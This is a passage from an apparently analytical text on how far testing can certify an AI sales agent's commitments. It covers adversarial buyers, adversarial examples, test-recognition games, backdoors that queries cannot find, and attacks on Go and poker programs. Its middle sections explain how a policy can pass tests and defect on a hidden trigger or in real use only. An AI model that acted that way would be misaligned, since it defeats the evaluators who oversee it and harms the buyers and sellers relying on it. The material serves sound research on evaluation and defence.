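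This measure also separates policy B from policy C, which has a one-in-a-million chance of a violation in every situation. With L = 100, a buyer can raise B's violation probability to one in 10,000 but can't raise C's. The bound L · p covers both policies because a clean test doesn't distinguish between them.

The test doesn't reveal L either, because L depends on the buyers and the channel they use. Duchi and Namkoong face a similar difficulty when they train models to withstand shifts in the data. They regard how much shift to allow for as an open question and offer only rules of thumb.

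#### Smoothed adversaries

Computer scientists arrived at the same limit while studying the simplex method, a standard procedure for planning problems such as scheduling and transport. The method is fast in practice but takes exponentially long on some specially built inputs. Smoothed analysis explains the difference by assuming that an adversary can choose a bad input but that a little noise then changes it. In the modern version, the adversary chooses a distribution that isn't too concentrated, and the input is drawn from it.

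*Smoothed Analysis of Online and Differentially Private Learning* (Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty, 2020) applies this idea to machine learning. Its adversary may use any distribution whose density is at most 1/σ times that of the uniform distribution. This is the density-ratio limit with L = 1/σ and the uniform distribution in place of D.

They illustrate this with a learner trying to locate a cut-off between 0 and 1. The learner halves the range of possible cut-offs at each step, and the adversary tries to place the next example inside the remaining range. An adversary with unlimited precision can do this forever, but a smoothed adversary can no longer be sure of hitting the range once it is narrower than σ. Similarly, a buyer with L = 100 who knows B's reference can bring that situation about in at most one negotiation in 10,000.

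In *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* (2021), the same three researchers connect tilting to repeated random tries. The idea is easiest to see for a single choice. Draw situations from D one after another, and accept each with probability Q(s)/(L · D(s)), which is never above 1. The first accepted situation has exactly the distribution Q, and each draw has a 1/L chance of acceptance. One tilted choice is therefore like a pick from a series of plain draws that is L draws long on average. The two kinds of buyer have similar limits:

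| k or L | At least one violation in k random tries | Violation in one negotiation with density ratio L |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 0.30% | 0.30% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 26% | 30% |
| 10,000 | 95% | no limit |

Their theorem covers an adversary who makes t choices and adapts each one to all earlier events. With probability at least 1 − t(1 − σ)^k, all t choices lie among k · t independent plain draws. For a buyer with L = 100, ten choices lie among 10,000 plain draws with a probability of 99.96%. So a buyer who learns from every round is no more dangerous than a large enough number of random tries. For a single commitment, adding up the limits for each negotiation gives a tighter figure, 30% for ten negotiations.

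The density limit is a strong assumption, since it also rules out replay. A buyer who sends the same script every time puts all the probability on one situation. A text negotiation has no natural noise to prevent this, because a typed message reaches the agent exactly as the buyer wrote it, so the seller would have to add noise for the limit to hold.

### Choosing the type of situation

Many buyers can choose the type of negotiation even if they can't control its details. They might pick the product line, the language or a story about an earlier agreement. A category that makes up one in 2,000 of D appears about five times in 10,000 draws. If none of the five contains a violation, the upper limit on the violation rate in that category is 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or 45%. The density-ratio bound with L = 2,000 gives 60%, so using only the category's own five draws gives a slightly tighter limit.

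*DORO* (2021), a paper on training models for several groups at once, gives a more general link between the two methods: conditional value at risk at the smallest group's share is an upper bound on the risk in the worst group. A tester who knows that no category is rarer than one in 2,000 can therefore use L = 2,000 without knowing what the categories are. If the tester does know the categories, sampling each one on purpose works much better.

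Suppose there are 1,000 categories and the seller wants to show that the violation rate in each is below 0.1%. For one category alone, this takes 2,995 clean draws. But a buyer who reads the report can choose the category with the weakest evidence, so all 1,000 limits must hold together. If each had its own 5% chance of being wrong, about 50 could be. The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% among the categories, which leaves each with an error level of 0.005%. The number of clean draws per category is then

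ln(0.00005) / ln(0.999) ≈ 9,900.

That is only 3.3 times as many as for one category, because the number of draws needed per category grows with the logarithm of the number of categories. The total across all categories is 9.9 million draws, which would take 69 days if a thousand copies ran ten-minute negotiations at once.

#### A definition from forensic software

In *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software* (2022), Abebe, Hardt and colleagues propose this kind of test for software that American prosecutors use as evidence. One example is probabilistic genotyping, which estimates how strongly a mixed DNA sample points to the defendant. They imagine a tool that is right for 99% of DNA mixtures and always wrong for the other 1%. A study of a broad sample of mixtures would show high accuracy, but the tool would still be wrong for any defendant whose mixture is in the 1%.

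Their definition has two parts. F is a family of distributions over inputs, and "check" is a test that a tool either passes or fails on a given distribution. A tool A passes robust adversarial testing if

check(A, Q) = Pass for every distribution Q in F.

The tool must therefore pass the check on the worst distribution in the family F. The defence lawyer chooses both F and the check to suit the case. If the crime-scene sample has two contributors and between 100 and 200 picograms of DNA, one distribution in F might consist of other samples like that. Another might consist of two-person samples analysed with equipment from the same manufacturer.

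The check fails if a distribution has too few cases for a confident estimate, and the seller's report should follow the same rule. A category with only five negotiations would then fail for lack of evidence, even if all five were clean. Listing "0 violations" for that category would make it look as safe as the rest.

The definition fits a defendant better than a buyer. A defendant's DNA sample already exists, and the lawyer looks for test cases that resemble it. Abebe and colleagues exclude trivial choices of F, such as a distribution that puts all its probability on one known failure, and they note that a court could throw out results from irrelevant inputs. A buyer has no such restriction and wants the kind of single known failure that the lawyer may not use.

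#### How many features the buyer can set

The 0.1% limit holds for a buyer who chooses the category and leaves the rest to chance, but not for one who also chooses the wording.

Finer categories give more protection but cost more. Abebe and colleagues suggest matching the defendant's case on several features at once, and cite research that lists more than 20 factors affecting genotyping software. Suppose a negotiation has 20 features with ten equally likely values each, and the buyer can set a few of them while the others vary independently. One negotiation then provides evidence about many combinations at the same time, which saves a lot of testing. To limit the violation rate to 0.1% for every combination, at 95% joint confidence, the tester needs roughly the following:

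| Features the buyer can set | Combinations to cover | Clean draws per combination | Total draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 8,300 | 83,000 |
| 2 | 19,000 | 12,800 | 1.3 million |
| 3 | 1,140,000 | 16,900 | 17 million |

Each extra feature the buyer can set multiplies the number of tests needed by more than ten. Testing every pair is practical for a seller with simulated buyers, and testing every triple is possible. If the buyer can set all 20 features, there are 10^20 combinations. The method therefore works when the buyer picks from a menu with a few choices, but is infeasible for free text.

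### Small changes to an ordinary situation

Another kind of buyer begins with an ordinary negotiation and may change it only slightly. Much of the research on adversarial examples uses this rule. Gilmer and colleagues, in their paper on the rules of such games, found it in well over fifty papers, but they couldn't find a convincing real case in which the change had to be imperceptible. Malware authors, for instance, write whatever program achieves their aim. In the lecture quoted earlier, Goodfellow calls the small-change game "the drosophila of adversarial machine learning", meaning a simple research subject, like the fruit fly in genetics. The game's main lesson for the seller is that a violating set can be extremely rare and still be close to almost every ordinary situation.

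#### The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality

The clearest proof concerns points with n coordinates, each an independent draw from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let V be any set of such points with probability p, and let Φ(x) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality says that a random point lies within distance r of V with probability at least

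Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r).

If p is one in a million, as for policy B, Φ⁻¹(p) is −4.75. For a probability of 95%, the sum in the brackets must be 1.64, so r is about 6.4. At least 95% of all points lie within that distance of V, whatever V's shape. In 10,000 dimensions, a typical point has length √10,000 = 100, and two random points are about 141 apart. So for most points, a change of about 6% of their length is enough to reach V, although random sampling hits V only about once in a million draws.

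The hard part of the proof is showing that, of all sets with a given probability, a half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary) has the fewest points near it. If V is the half-space where the first coordinate is below −4.75, a point's distance from V depends only on that coordinate, although the other 9,999 add to the point's length. The points within 6.4 units of V are therefore those whose first coordinate is below 1.64, which is 95% of all points.

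Reducing the violation rate does little to increase this distance. The radius for 95% of points is 5.1 at a violation rate of 0.03%, 6.4 at one in a million, and 7.6 at one in a billion. A policy with a violation rate 300,000 times lower may thus be only 50% further from failure.

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with small colour photographs, which have 3,072 coordinates. Suppose a classifier with a flat boundary errs on 1% of the noisy versions of a photograph, where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 per coordinate. A typical noisy version is 5.54 units from the original, but the nearest error is 0.23 units away, more than 20 times closer. With three coordinates, the nearest error would be further away than the typical noisy version.

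They then measured five neural networks on photographs. For each photograph, they compared the error rate under random noise with the distance from a typical noisy version to the nearest error a search could find. The results were close to the theoretical limit. Nearby errors were about as far away as the error rate in noise would predict, so no strange defect in the networks was needed to explain them.

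#### Errors that random testing missed

The inequality proves that close violations exist but doesn't give a way to find them. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, showed that a search can succeed in practice. They trained a network to tell apart points from two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. They tested it on 20 million random points and saw no errors, which puts the 95% upper limit on the error rate at about one in 6.7 million.

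A search that moved along the sphere in the direction that increased the network's loss fastest did find errors. On the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error found was 0.18, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. These errors also belonged to the test distribution, since every point on the sphere is equally likely.

A second, simpler network also passed the 20-million-point test, although 325 of the 500 coefficients in its formula were outside the range that a perfect classifier needs. The researchers estimated its error rate at about 10^−20, so random tries would almost never reveal a fault. But someone who can read the coefficients can find one immediately by choosing a point along the axis of a wrong coefficient. Of these experiments, this one provides the strongest evidence against the argument that a rare enough fault is safe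 because nobody will find it.

Whether the search found errors depended on the number of dimensions. When the researchers trained the first kind of network on data with fewer than 100 dimensions, their search eventually found no errors. They caution that a failed search doesn't prove there are none.

#### From spheres to real data

Real data need not behave like points on a sphere. The same researchers constructed a hypothetical set containing 1% of the images of handwritten digits, and the average distance from an image to this set was 6.59. For an ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate, the average distance to the nearest error was only 1.3, although geometry would have allowed it to be about five times as far. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) also found that, in most settings, the best robustly trained image classifiers made far more errors than geometry requires.

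This gap means a designer may be able to push errors further away without eliminating them. It doesn't reassure the buyer or the seller about an existing network, because the inequality sets only a maximum distance to the errors, which can be much closer.

#### What carries over to text

The natural measure of distance between two text messages is the number of words that differ, called the Hamming distance, because text has no normally distributed coordinates and half a word isn't a possible change. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) gives a version of the result for sequences of n independent elements. For any set with probability ε, all but a share δ of sequences are within C · √(n · ln(1/(εδ))) changes of the set, where C is a constant.

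By a standard inequality, if a set of violating sequences has probability one in a million, at least 95% of sequences of 1,000 independent words can be turned into violating ones by changing at most 122 words. For sequences of 100 words, the figure is 39. The share of words that may need to change falls from 39% at 100 words to about 12% at 1,000, so the result is fairly weak for a short message and stronger for a long negotiation.

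*Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (2018) proves that a polynomial-time algorithm can find nearby failures when the elements are independent and nearness is measured by Hamming distance. Such an algorithm only needs to draw samples and check whether a sequence is in the failing set, and a buyer with a copy of the policy can do both. However, an early guarantee of this kind, with about √n changes, applies to failing sets whose probability shrinks only slowly as the sequences get longer, so it doesn't ensure a quick search for a one-in-a-million fault.

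None of these theorems applies directly to language, because the words in a sentence depend heavily on one another. The theorems also start from a violating set, which the seller's policy may not have.

For text, the distance to a violation can be much shorter or much longer than the theorems suggest. With policy B, a buyer can turn any negotiation into a breach, even a 50-page one, by changing at most six digits. Another policy might give in only after forty offers in a particular order, and few ordinary negotiations come close to that sequence. Both faults could have the same one-in-a-million probability, so the violation rate alone doesn't determine how much a buyer would have to change.

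## Policies made to pass the test and fail on a hidden signal

All the faults so far got into the policy by accident. But a trainer who knows a test is coming can deliberately produce a policy that passes it and breaks the commitment afterwards. Volkswagen did this with diesel cars, whose software detected an emissions test and switched to a low-emission mode until the test was over. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen et al., 2025) lists several similar cases. Some smartphones boost their performance during common benchmarks. HP printers accepted other makers' ink cartridges during testing, but HP had programmed them to start rejecting those cartridges several months after a firmware update.

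The same thing can happen without anyone intending it. In one experiment with digital organisms, researchers wanted to avoid fast replication and checked for it in certain test episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate fast in all the other episodes.

A Volkswagen-style policy relies on some difference between the test and real use. If every simulated buyer sends a product sheet in the same format, a seller's agent could keep to its price floor only when it receives that sheet. A policy with a backdoor, as a secret signal of this kind is usually called, doesn't need such a difference, because it keeps its commitment in both the test and ordinary use until the signal arrives. The seller could plant a backdoor to get out of its refund promise, and a contractor who trained the agent could sell one to buyers who want to get below the price floor. Making tests more realistic can expose a Volkswagen-style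 policy but does little to reveal a backdoor.

### Telling a test from real use

Kovařík and colleagues analyse test recognition as a game between a company and an AI system. Before the tests, there is a 50% chance that the system is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developer didn't want. The company runs 1,000 tests. If it sees no defection (the paper's word for a harmful act), it uses the system 10,000 times.

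Suppose a misaligned system defects at random in 1% of cases, both in tests and in use. It passes all 1,000 tests with probability 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%, so a clean result cuts the odds of misalignment to less than one in 20,000. That confidence depends heavily on the assumed 1%. A system that defects in one case in 10,000 passes all the tests about 90% of the time, so a clean result hardly changes the odds.

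If the system can tell tests from real use, it can comply in every test and defect in every real case. A misaligned system that does this is as certain to pass as a sound one, so if the odds between the two start even, they are still even after a million clean tests.

The company might instead manage to make tests and real cases indistinguishable. The system then has to defect with the same probability x everywhere. If it gains only from defections in use, it does best by maximising

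(1 − x)^1000 · x · 10,000,

which is its chance of passing times the expected number of defections afterwards. The best x is 1/1,001. The system passes 37% of the time and then defects about ten times. With 2,000 tests, the best x is half as large, so the system would defect about five times but would still pass 37% of the time. Extra tests therefore reduce the harm without making it likelier that the company catches the system.

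It is hard to make tests imitate real use perfectly, and a small gap can be enough for a system to defect undetected. Suppose 1% of real cases contain something that never occurs in a test, such as a payment confirmation from a real bank. The system's best policy is then to defect only in those cases. It will pass every test, however many the company runs, and defect about 100 times in 10,000 real uses. Clues that occur only in tests are less of a problem for the company. The system may defect when it sees no such clue, because that suggests real use, but some tests also lack the clue and can catch it.

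Current language models are fairly good at recognising tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts from tests and real use and asked which came from tests. Depending on the model, a random test transcript was rated more test-like than a random real one 76% to 89% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The newest model in each of the three commercial families did best.

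Li and colleagues measured only whether models recognise a test, and a model that recognises a test may not act on it. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites work by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only five of 25 models had a "compliance gap", a difference in how often they complied, of more than 1%. This result is reassuring about models that nobody has trained to cheat, but it is little evidence about a policy whose author wants it to cheat.

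One remedy is to build the test from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message and had an unreleased OpenAI model write the next reply. Models classified these conversations as tests about as rarely as they did real traffic. The predicted rates of misbehaviour were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for a form of cheating called "calculator hacking", predicted at 1.7 cases per 100,000 when the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one.

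A test like this would probably have exposed a Volkswagen-style policy, but it can't expose one that waits for a signal no past customer has sent. Even if a few customers had sent the signal by chance, the test would probably have missed the policy, because the study's threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour was about 0.003% of traffic. That is 30 times the violation rate of policy B, which sells at $50 to anyone who quotes the reference 482913.

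### How far off an estimate can be

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how badly a hidden trigger can mislead a tester. Let ε be the probability that a test situation contains the trigger, and δ the probability that a situation in real use does. Losses run from 0 to 1, and L is the difference in expected loss between situations with the trigger and situations without it. The tester draws n situations from the test distribution and estimates the expected loss in use. Whatever method the tester uses, there is a policy for which the expected error is at least

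(δL/4) · (1 − ε)^n.

The proof compares two policies that differ only on the trigger, like policies A and B. With probability (1 − ε)^n, no test situation contains the trigger, so the tester must give both policies the same estimate even though their true losses differ by at least δL. The 4 in the formula makes the bound looser than necessary. The errors for the two policies add up to at least δL, so their average is at least δL/2, which doubles the bound.

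If a buyer facing policy B always quotes the reference, ε is one in a million and δ is 1. L is also 1 if a breach counts as a loss of 1 and anything else as 0. With 10,000 test negotiations, Srivastava's formula gives an expected error of at least 25 percentage points in the estimated breach rate. The doubled bound gives almost 50, so a tester would do about as well by guessing 50% without running any test.

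The theorem also applies when nobody has planted a hidden signal. In one of Srivastava's examples, a self-driving car's test data contain very little snow, but its owner drives only in a snowy region. Here δ is close to 1 because of where the owner lives.

A tester doesn't have to sample at random, and can choose each query in the light of earlier answers. For such testers, Srivastava proves a second bound. It uses a trigger so well scattered that every possible input has the same probability ε of setting it off, which leaves the tester with no good place to look. After n queries, the tester has found the trigger with probability at most nε, and the error in the worst case is at least

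(εL/4) · (1 − nε).

For the same numbers this comes to 0.00000025, a million times smaller than the first bound. The formula has ε where the first one had δ because, as Srivastava explains, a trigger that nobody knows is also unknown to the counterparty. Whatever situation the counterparty picks, the chance that it contains the trigger is ε, the same as in the test. A perfectly hidden trigger therefore gives the counterparty no advantage, at least until somebody stumbles on it and starts to repeat it. To make failure nearly certain, the counterparty has to know something the tester doesn't.

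In the third theorem, the counterparty has that knowledge in the form of a trapdoor, the secret needed to reverse a trapdoor one-way function. Such a function is easy to compute forwards but practically impossible to reverse without the secret. A situation sets off the violation only if it contains the solution to a reversal puzzle. A random test situation almost never contains it, but a counterparty with the trapdoor can solve the puzzle every time, so δ is 1. A tester who can only run queries, with a realistic amount of computing time, has almost no better than an even chance of telling this policy from a safe one.

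This result assumes that the tester cannot compute the function forwards. A tester who could would pick a solution, compute the matching puzzle and trigger the violation on the first query. Srivastava states that the theorem fails in that case. The assumption is hard to justify for a published policy, because the network has to compute the function to check for the trigger, and the buyer has the network.

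Srivastava builds the policies in these theorems as worst cases and doesn't suggest that ordinary training produces them. The theorems matter most to readers who have reason to distrust the trainer.

### Backdoors that queries can't find

An earlier result avoids the problem with published policies. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a loan-approval program. The bank checks the program's accuracy on a sample of past applications, but the firm has planted a backdoor. The firm sells customers a "profile-cleaning" service that tells them which small details to change, such as the last digits of the loan amount, to get approved.

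A backdoor can be undetectable at two levels. It is black-box undetectable if nobody without the key can tell the altered model from an honestly trained one by running it. It is white-box undetectable if they still can't when given all the weights. Both definitions assume that the tester has a realistic amount of computing time.

Their first result uses digital signatures to reach the black-box level for any model. The owner of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Without the secret key, nobody can produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing many signed ones. The altered model differs from the unaltered one only on inputs that contain a valid signature. A tester who found such an input would have forged a signature, so any search method that could find one would also break the signature scheme.

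This still holds when the tester can read the model's code, because checking a signature takes only the public key. A buyer or auditor who inspected the network closely might notice the signature check, but couldn't produce an input that triggers the violation.

Signatures also change who can use the fault. Unlike policy B's reference, a signature is valid for only one message, so someone who sees a signed message can resend it but can't adapt it to another deal. A contractor could therefore charge each buyer separately.

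The second result holds at the white-box level, but only for two simple kinds of network with one hidden layer. The trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the algorithm's random numbers. For one of the two kinds, detecting the tampering is as hard as solving the lattice problems that underlie encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. A buyer with a complete record of the training data and code would therefore still need to know where the random numbers came from. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the buyer could supply them, or that several parties could generate them together.

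More training may not remove a backdoor either. A trainer can provably convert any network into one of similar size that gives the same answers but does not change under further training by gradient descent, the standard method.

#### Larger networks and language models

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) extends the white-box result to any training method, provided the trainer obfuscates the network before releasing it. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but nobody can understand its code. Companies have honest reasons to obfuscate a network, such as protecting trade secrets or private training data. The theorem assumes indistinguishability obfuscation, a strong form in which nobody can tell apart the obfuscated versions of two programs that behave identically.

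A second theorem covers language models. It needs the further assumption that a short code can be hidden in ordinary-looking text. An agent could then receive its signal in a message that a human reader would find unremarkable.

Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) write in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that this kind of obfuscation is still far too inefficient for practical use. The theorem also applies only where honest sellers obfuscate their policies too. A seller who publishes a policy for others to inspect has little reason to obfuscate it, and a buyer could fairly refuse an obfuscated one.

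Bogdanov and colleagues also find a weakness in the 2022 white-box result. A backdoor is useful only if it lets its owner do something others can't. In the lattice-based version, someone without the key can find failures at least as good as those the key provides.

Their own theorem covers deep networks whose first layer compresses the input using fixed random numbers (a random projection). The weights of honest and altered networks follow almost the same probability distribution, so no tester could reliably tell them apart, even with unlimited computing power. The key lets its owner change any input a lot while barely changing the network's output, which could make a system treat two different things as the same. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find pairs of such different inputs whose outputs match nearly as closely. LLMs don't have this kind of first layer, so the theorem doesn't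 apply directly to the seller's agent.

| Result | Policies it covers | What the tester can use without success | Does one example give away the trick? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any model | Queries | No |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random numbers | Two kinds of one-layer network | All the weights | Yes, for the lattice-based kind |
| Kalavasis and colleagues, classifiers | Any network, if obfuscated | All the weights | No |
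| Kalavasis and colleagues, language models | Any language model, if obfuscated | All the weights | Left open |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer | All the weights and unlimited computing power | Yes |

### Recognising the trigger when it arrives

In all these results, the tester has the policy but has never seen the trigger. Someone who watches the policy in use has more information, because the trigger has to arrive before it can do harm. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) examines when a defender can recognise the trigger as it arrives.

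They set this up as a game:

1. The attacker picks a distribution of inputs and an honest function that answers yes or no.
2. Chance draws the trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker writes an altered function that gives the opposite answer on the trigger and differs from the honest one on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the honest function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to say which.

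The second step makes a defence possible. If the attacker could design both functions around a chosen trigger, they could give the honest function an odd exception at that input too. The defender would see one in either case and could only guess.

A defender with unlimited computing time can win by relearning the function. The defender records the suspect function's answers on a small random sample of inputs, learns a new function from them, and checks what it predicts for the input that has just arrived. After repeating this many times with new samples, the defender takes a majority vote of the predictions and raises the alarm if it disagrees with the suspect function. This works because a small sample will probably miss the altered inputs, so most of the new functions don't contain the backdoor.

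The method's accuracy depends on how flexible the class of functions is. The usual measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs for which the class can produce every possible combination of answers. The proof limits the defender's chance of error to at most about 15 × VC dimension × ε, where ε is the probability of the trigger. For a VC dimension of 1,000 and a trigger with a probability of one in a million, that is 1.5%. The VC dimension of neural networks generally grows with the number of weights. For a VC dimension of a billion, ε would have to be well below one in 15 billion for the bound to be useful.

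A rarer trigger is harder to find in a test but, in principle, easier to recognise when it arrives. A signature is easily rare enough to meet the condition, but the relearning method takes exponential time.

Whether a defender with realistic computing time can detect the trigger depends on the class of functions. If an efficient algorithm can learn the class from examples, an efficient defence exists. But Christiano and colleagues prove that, if secure obfuscation is possible, no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing for the class of all circuits of reasonable size. An attacker could use obfuscation to keep the defender from recognising the trigger even when it arrives.

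Christiano and colleagues also describe a defence that takes very little computation, for decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. To change the answer for only a tiny share of inputs, the attacker needs a long chain of questions, in either the altered tree or the original. Ordinary inputs rarely follow such a chain. The defender counts the questions and flags the input if there are unusually many, which works when all inputs are equally likely. A similar defence for a neural network would look for an internal mechanism active on the trigger and on almost nothing else. They say that few such defences exist.

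Srivastava calculates how much a detector of this kind could add to a test. Suppose it catches 90% of triggers and raises a false alarm on 10% of other situations. The theorem then requires about 61,700 situations from real use, and as many from the test, to estimate the loss in use to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. But a tester who has situations from real use can run the policy on them and count the failures, and a standard inequality shows that 738 would be enough for the same precision and confidence.

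The defence's guarantee to the seller depends on the trigger being random. The theorem assumes that the contractor's method works for any customer reference and that the contractor is then assigned one at random, so it doesn't cover a contractor who chooses the reference first and builds the whole policy around it.

#### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) let the attacker choose the input, as a buyer does. They aim to remove the backdoor without detecting it, and compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs without your having to see them.

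The idea comes from older work on programs that correct themselves. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo some n (like hours on a clock) and gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. A user needs x + y, which may be one of the bad inputs. The user picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results. Each step gives the program a random-looking input, so all three answers are right about 61% of the time. Repeating this with new values of u and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely. An attacker who corrupted the program's answer for x + y gains almost nothing, because the user never asks for that sum directly.

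This turns a guarantee about the average input into one for every input, which the seller's clean test doesn't provide. It works for addition because the user can rebuild any one answer from answers to random questions. The 2024 paper proves similar results for tasks whose correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain simple yes-or-no functions. Nobody knows how to rebuild an agent's reply to one buyer from its replies to random other buyers, but a price floor is simple enough that a program outside the network can compare each offer with $100 instead.

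## What happened when opponents chose the situation

A policy can fail against an opponent who chooses the situation even if nobody planted a backdoor in it. Researchers have taken programs that had done well in ordinary use, let someone search for their weaknesses, and measured how much worse the programs did. Some of these cases resemble the seller's price floor much more closely than others.

### A superhuman Go program

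KataGo is the strongest open-source program for Go, a board game in which two players surround territory and capture each other's stones. Its neural network suggests moves, and the program looks ahead through positions that could follow. Programmers measure this lookahead in "visits" per move. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents to beat one fixed version of KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but didn't use its weights, much like a buyer who runs the seller's published policy without trying to read it. Each opponent learned by playing against KataGo, and when it looked ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. It started against early, weak versions and moved on to stronger ones as its win rate rose.

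The first opponent won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without lookahead. Training it took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the computer scoring rules. After the researchers added a rule against early passing, this opponent lost all 1,000 of its games.

Repeating the training against the patched version produced a second opponent. At 4,096 visits, it won 95.7% of 1,052 games against the patched KataGo and 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then captures the whole ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, often until one move before the capture.

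Both opponents lose to human amateurs, so they aren't winning through skill at Go. KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games when its lookahead was increased to ten million visits per move, which takes over an hour on high-end home hardware.

Ordinary play had not exposed the fault. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals used it for practice and analysis, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before. Finding the second opponent took 2,223 days of computing on a single graphics processor, about 14% of what KataGo's own training had used. Copying its method was much easier. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

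Two other superhuman programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the second opponent won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but the opponent loses to amateurs, so it should have won almost none of these games.

Losing a game is only loosely comparable to breaking a commitment, because KataGo's developers never promised that it would win, and no single rule separates a violation from a poor move. In other respects, Go should have favoured the policy. The opponent can only place legal stones, so it has far less freedom than a buyer who can type anything, and KataGo had trained on millions of games against itself, an opponent trying to beat it.

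### Three attempts to repair it

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of training games, at first 0.08%, from positions that contained the ring. The old opponent won steadily less often and lost all 50 games against a May 2023 version of KataGo at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the opponent further against the repaired program, and it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits.

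Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this repair and two other defences. They trained new opponents against each defended program:

| Defence | Visits per move by the defended program | New opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
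| Ring positions in training, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different type of neural network | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows can't be used to rank the defences, because each win rate was measured with a particular opponent and amount of lookahead. The 91% came from an opponent that didn't use the ring. Instead, it induced KataGo to give away two stones in a position where the rule against repeating earlier positions then stopped KataGo from recapturing. This trick worked less well when KataGo had more lookahead.

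For the second defence, the researchers trained the program against the latest opponent until its win rate levelled off, then trained the opponent against the improved program. They ran this cycle nine times. With at least 16 visits, the final program usually beat all the earlier opponents, so a test report based on those matches would have looked excellent. But the last opponent in the series won 42% of games against it at 65,536 visits, using another variant of the ring.

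A separate opponent, which had never met the intermediate versions, won 81% of games at 512 visits. Its training used less than 5% of the computing used for the defended program. At 4,096 visits it won only 4%, whereas the original KataGo had lost 97.3% of games at that setting. The repeated training made the program harder to beat but didn't remove the weakness.

In the third defence, Tseng and colleagues tested whether KataGo's convolutional network was the cause, since it processes the board in small neighbourhoods and might therefore misjudge a large ring. They trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can compare distant parts of the board directly. They estimate that it plays at the level of top humans with 32,768 visits. With twice that number, it lost 78% of games to a retrained opponent. With 512 visits, it also lost 2.5% of games to the original opponent, which had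 never played against a transformer.

Tseng and colleagues conclude that it is easy to defend against a fixed attack and much harder to defend against an attacker who adapts. A seller who retrains an agent on last month's successful message and then tests it on that message has checked only its defence against a fixed attack.

Most of the computing in the repair also went into searching, since training the opponents over the nine rounds took 18 times as much as training the defender. Searches that need less computing would therefore help defenders as well as attackers. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, a thesis from late 2025, presents MADRID as a fast way to find bad situations for game-playing agents without training an opponent.

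### Poker programs that would do better to fold

In poker, chance deals the cards and the opponent chooses only the bets. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, measured how much a program can lose to an opponent with this limited choice.

The game studied was two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, in which players can bet any number of their remaining chips. Before each hand, one player must put in a fixed stake called the big blind, and the other must put in half as much. A player who folds every hand therefore loses an average of three quarters of a big blind, or 750 thousandths, per hand.

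The best three programs at the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition were almost equal in ordinary matches. When they played one another, the margin was always less than 0.024 big blinds per hand.

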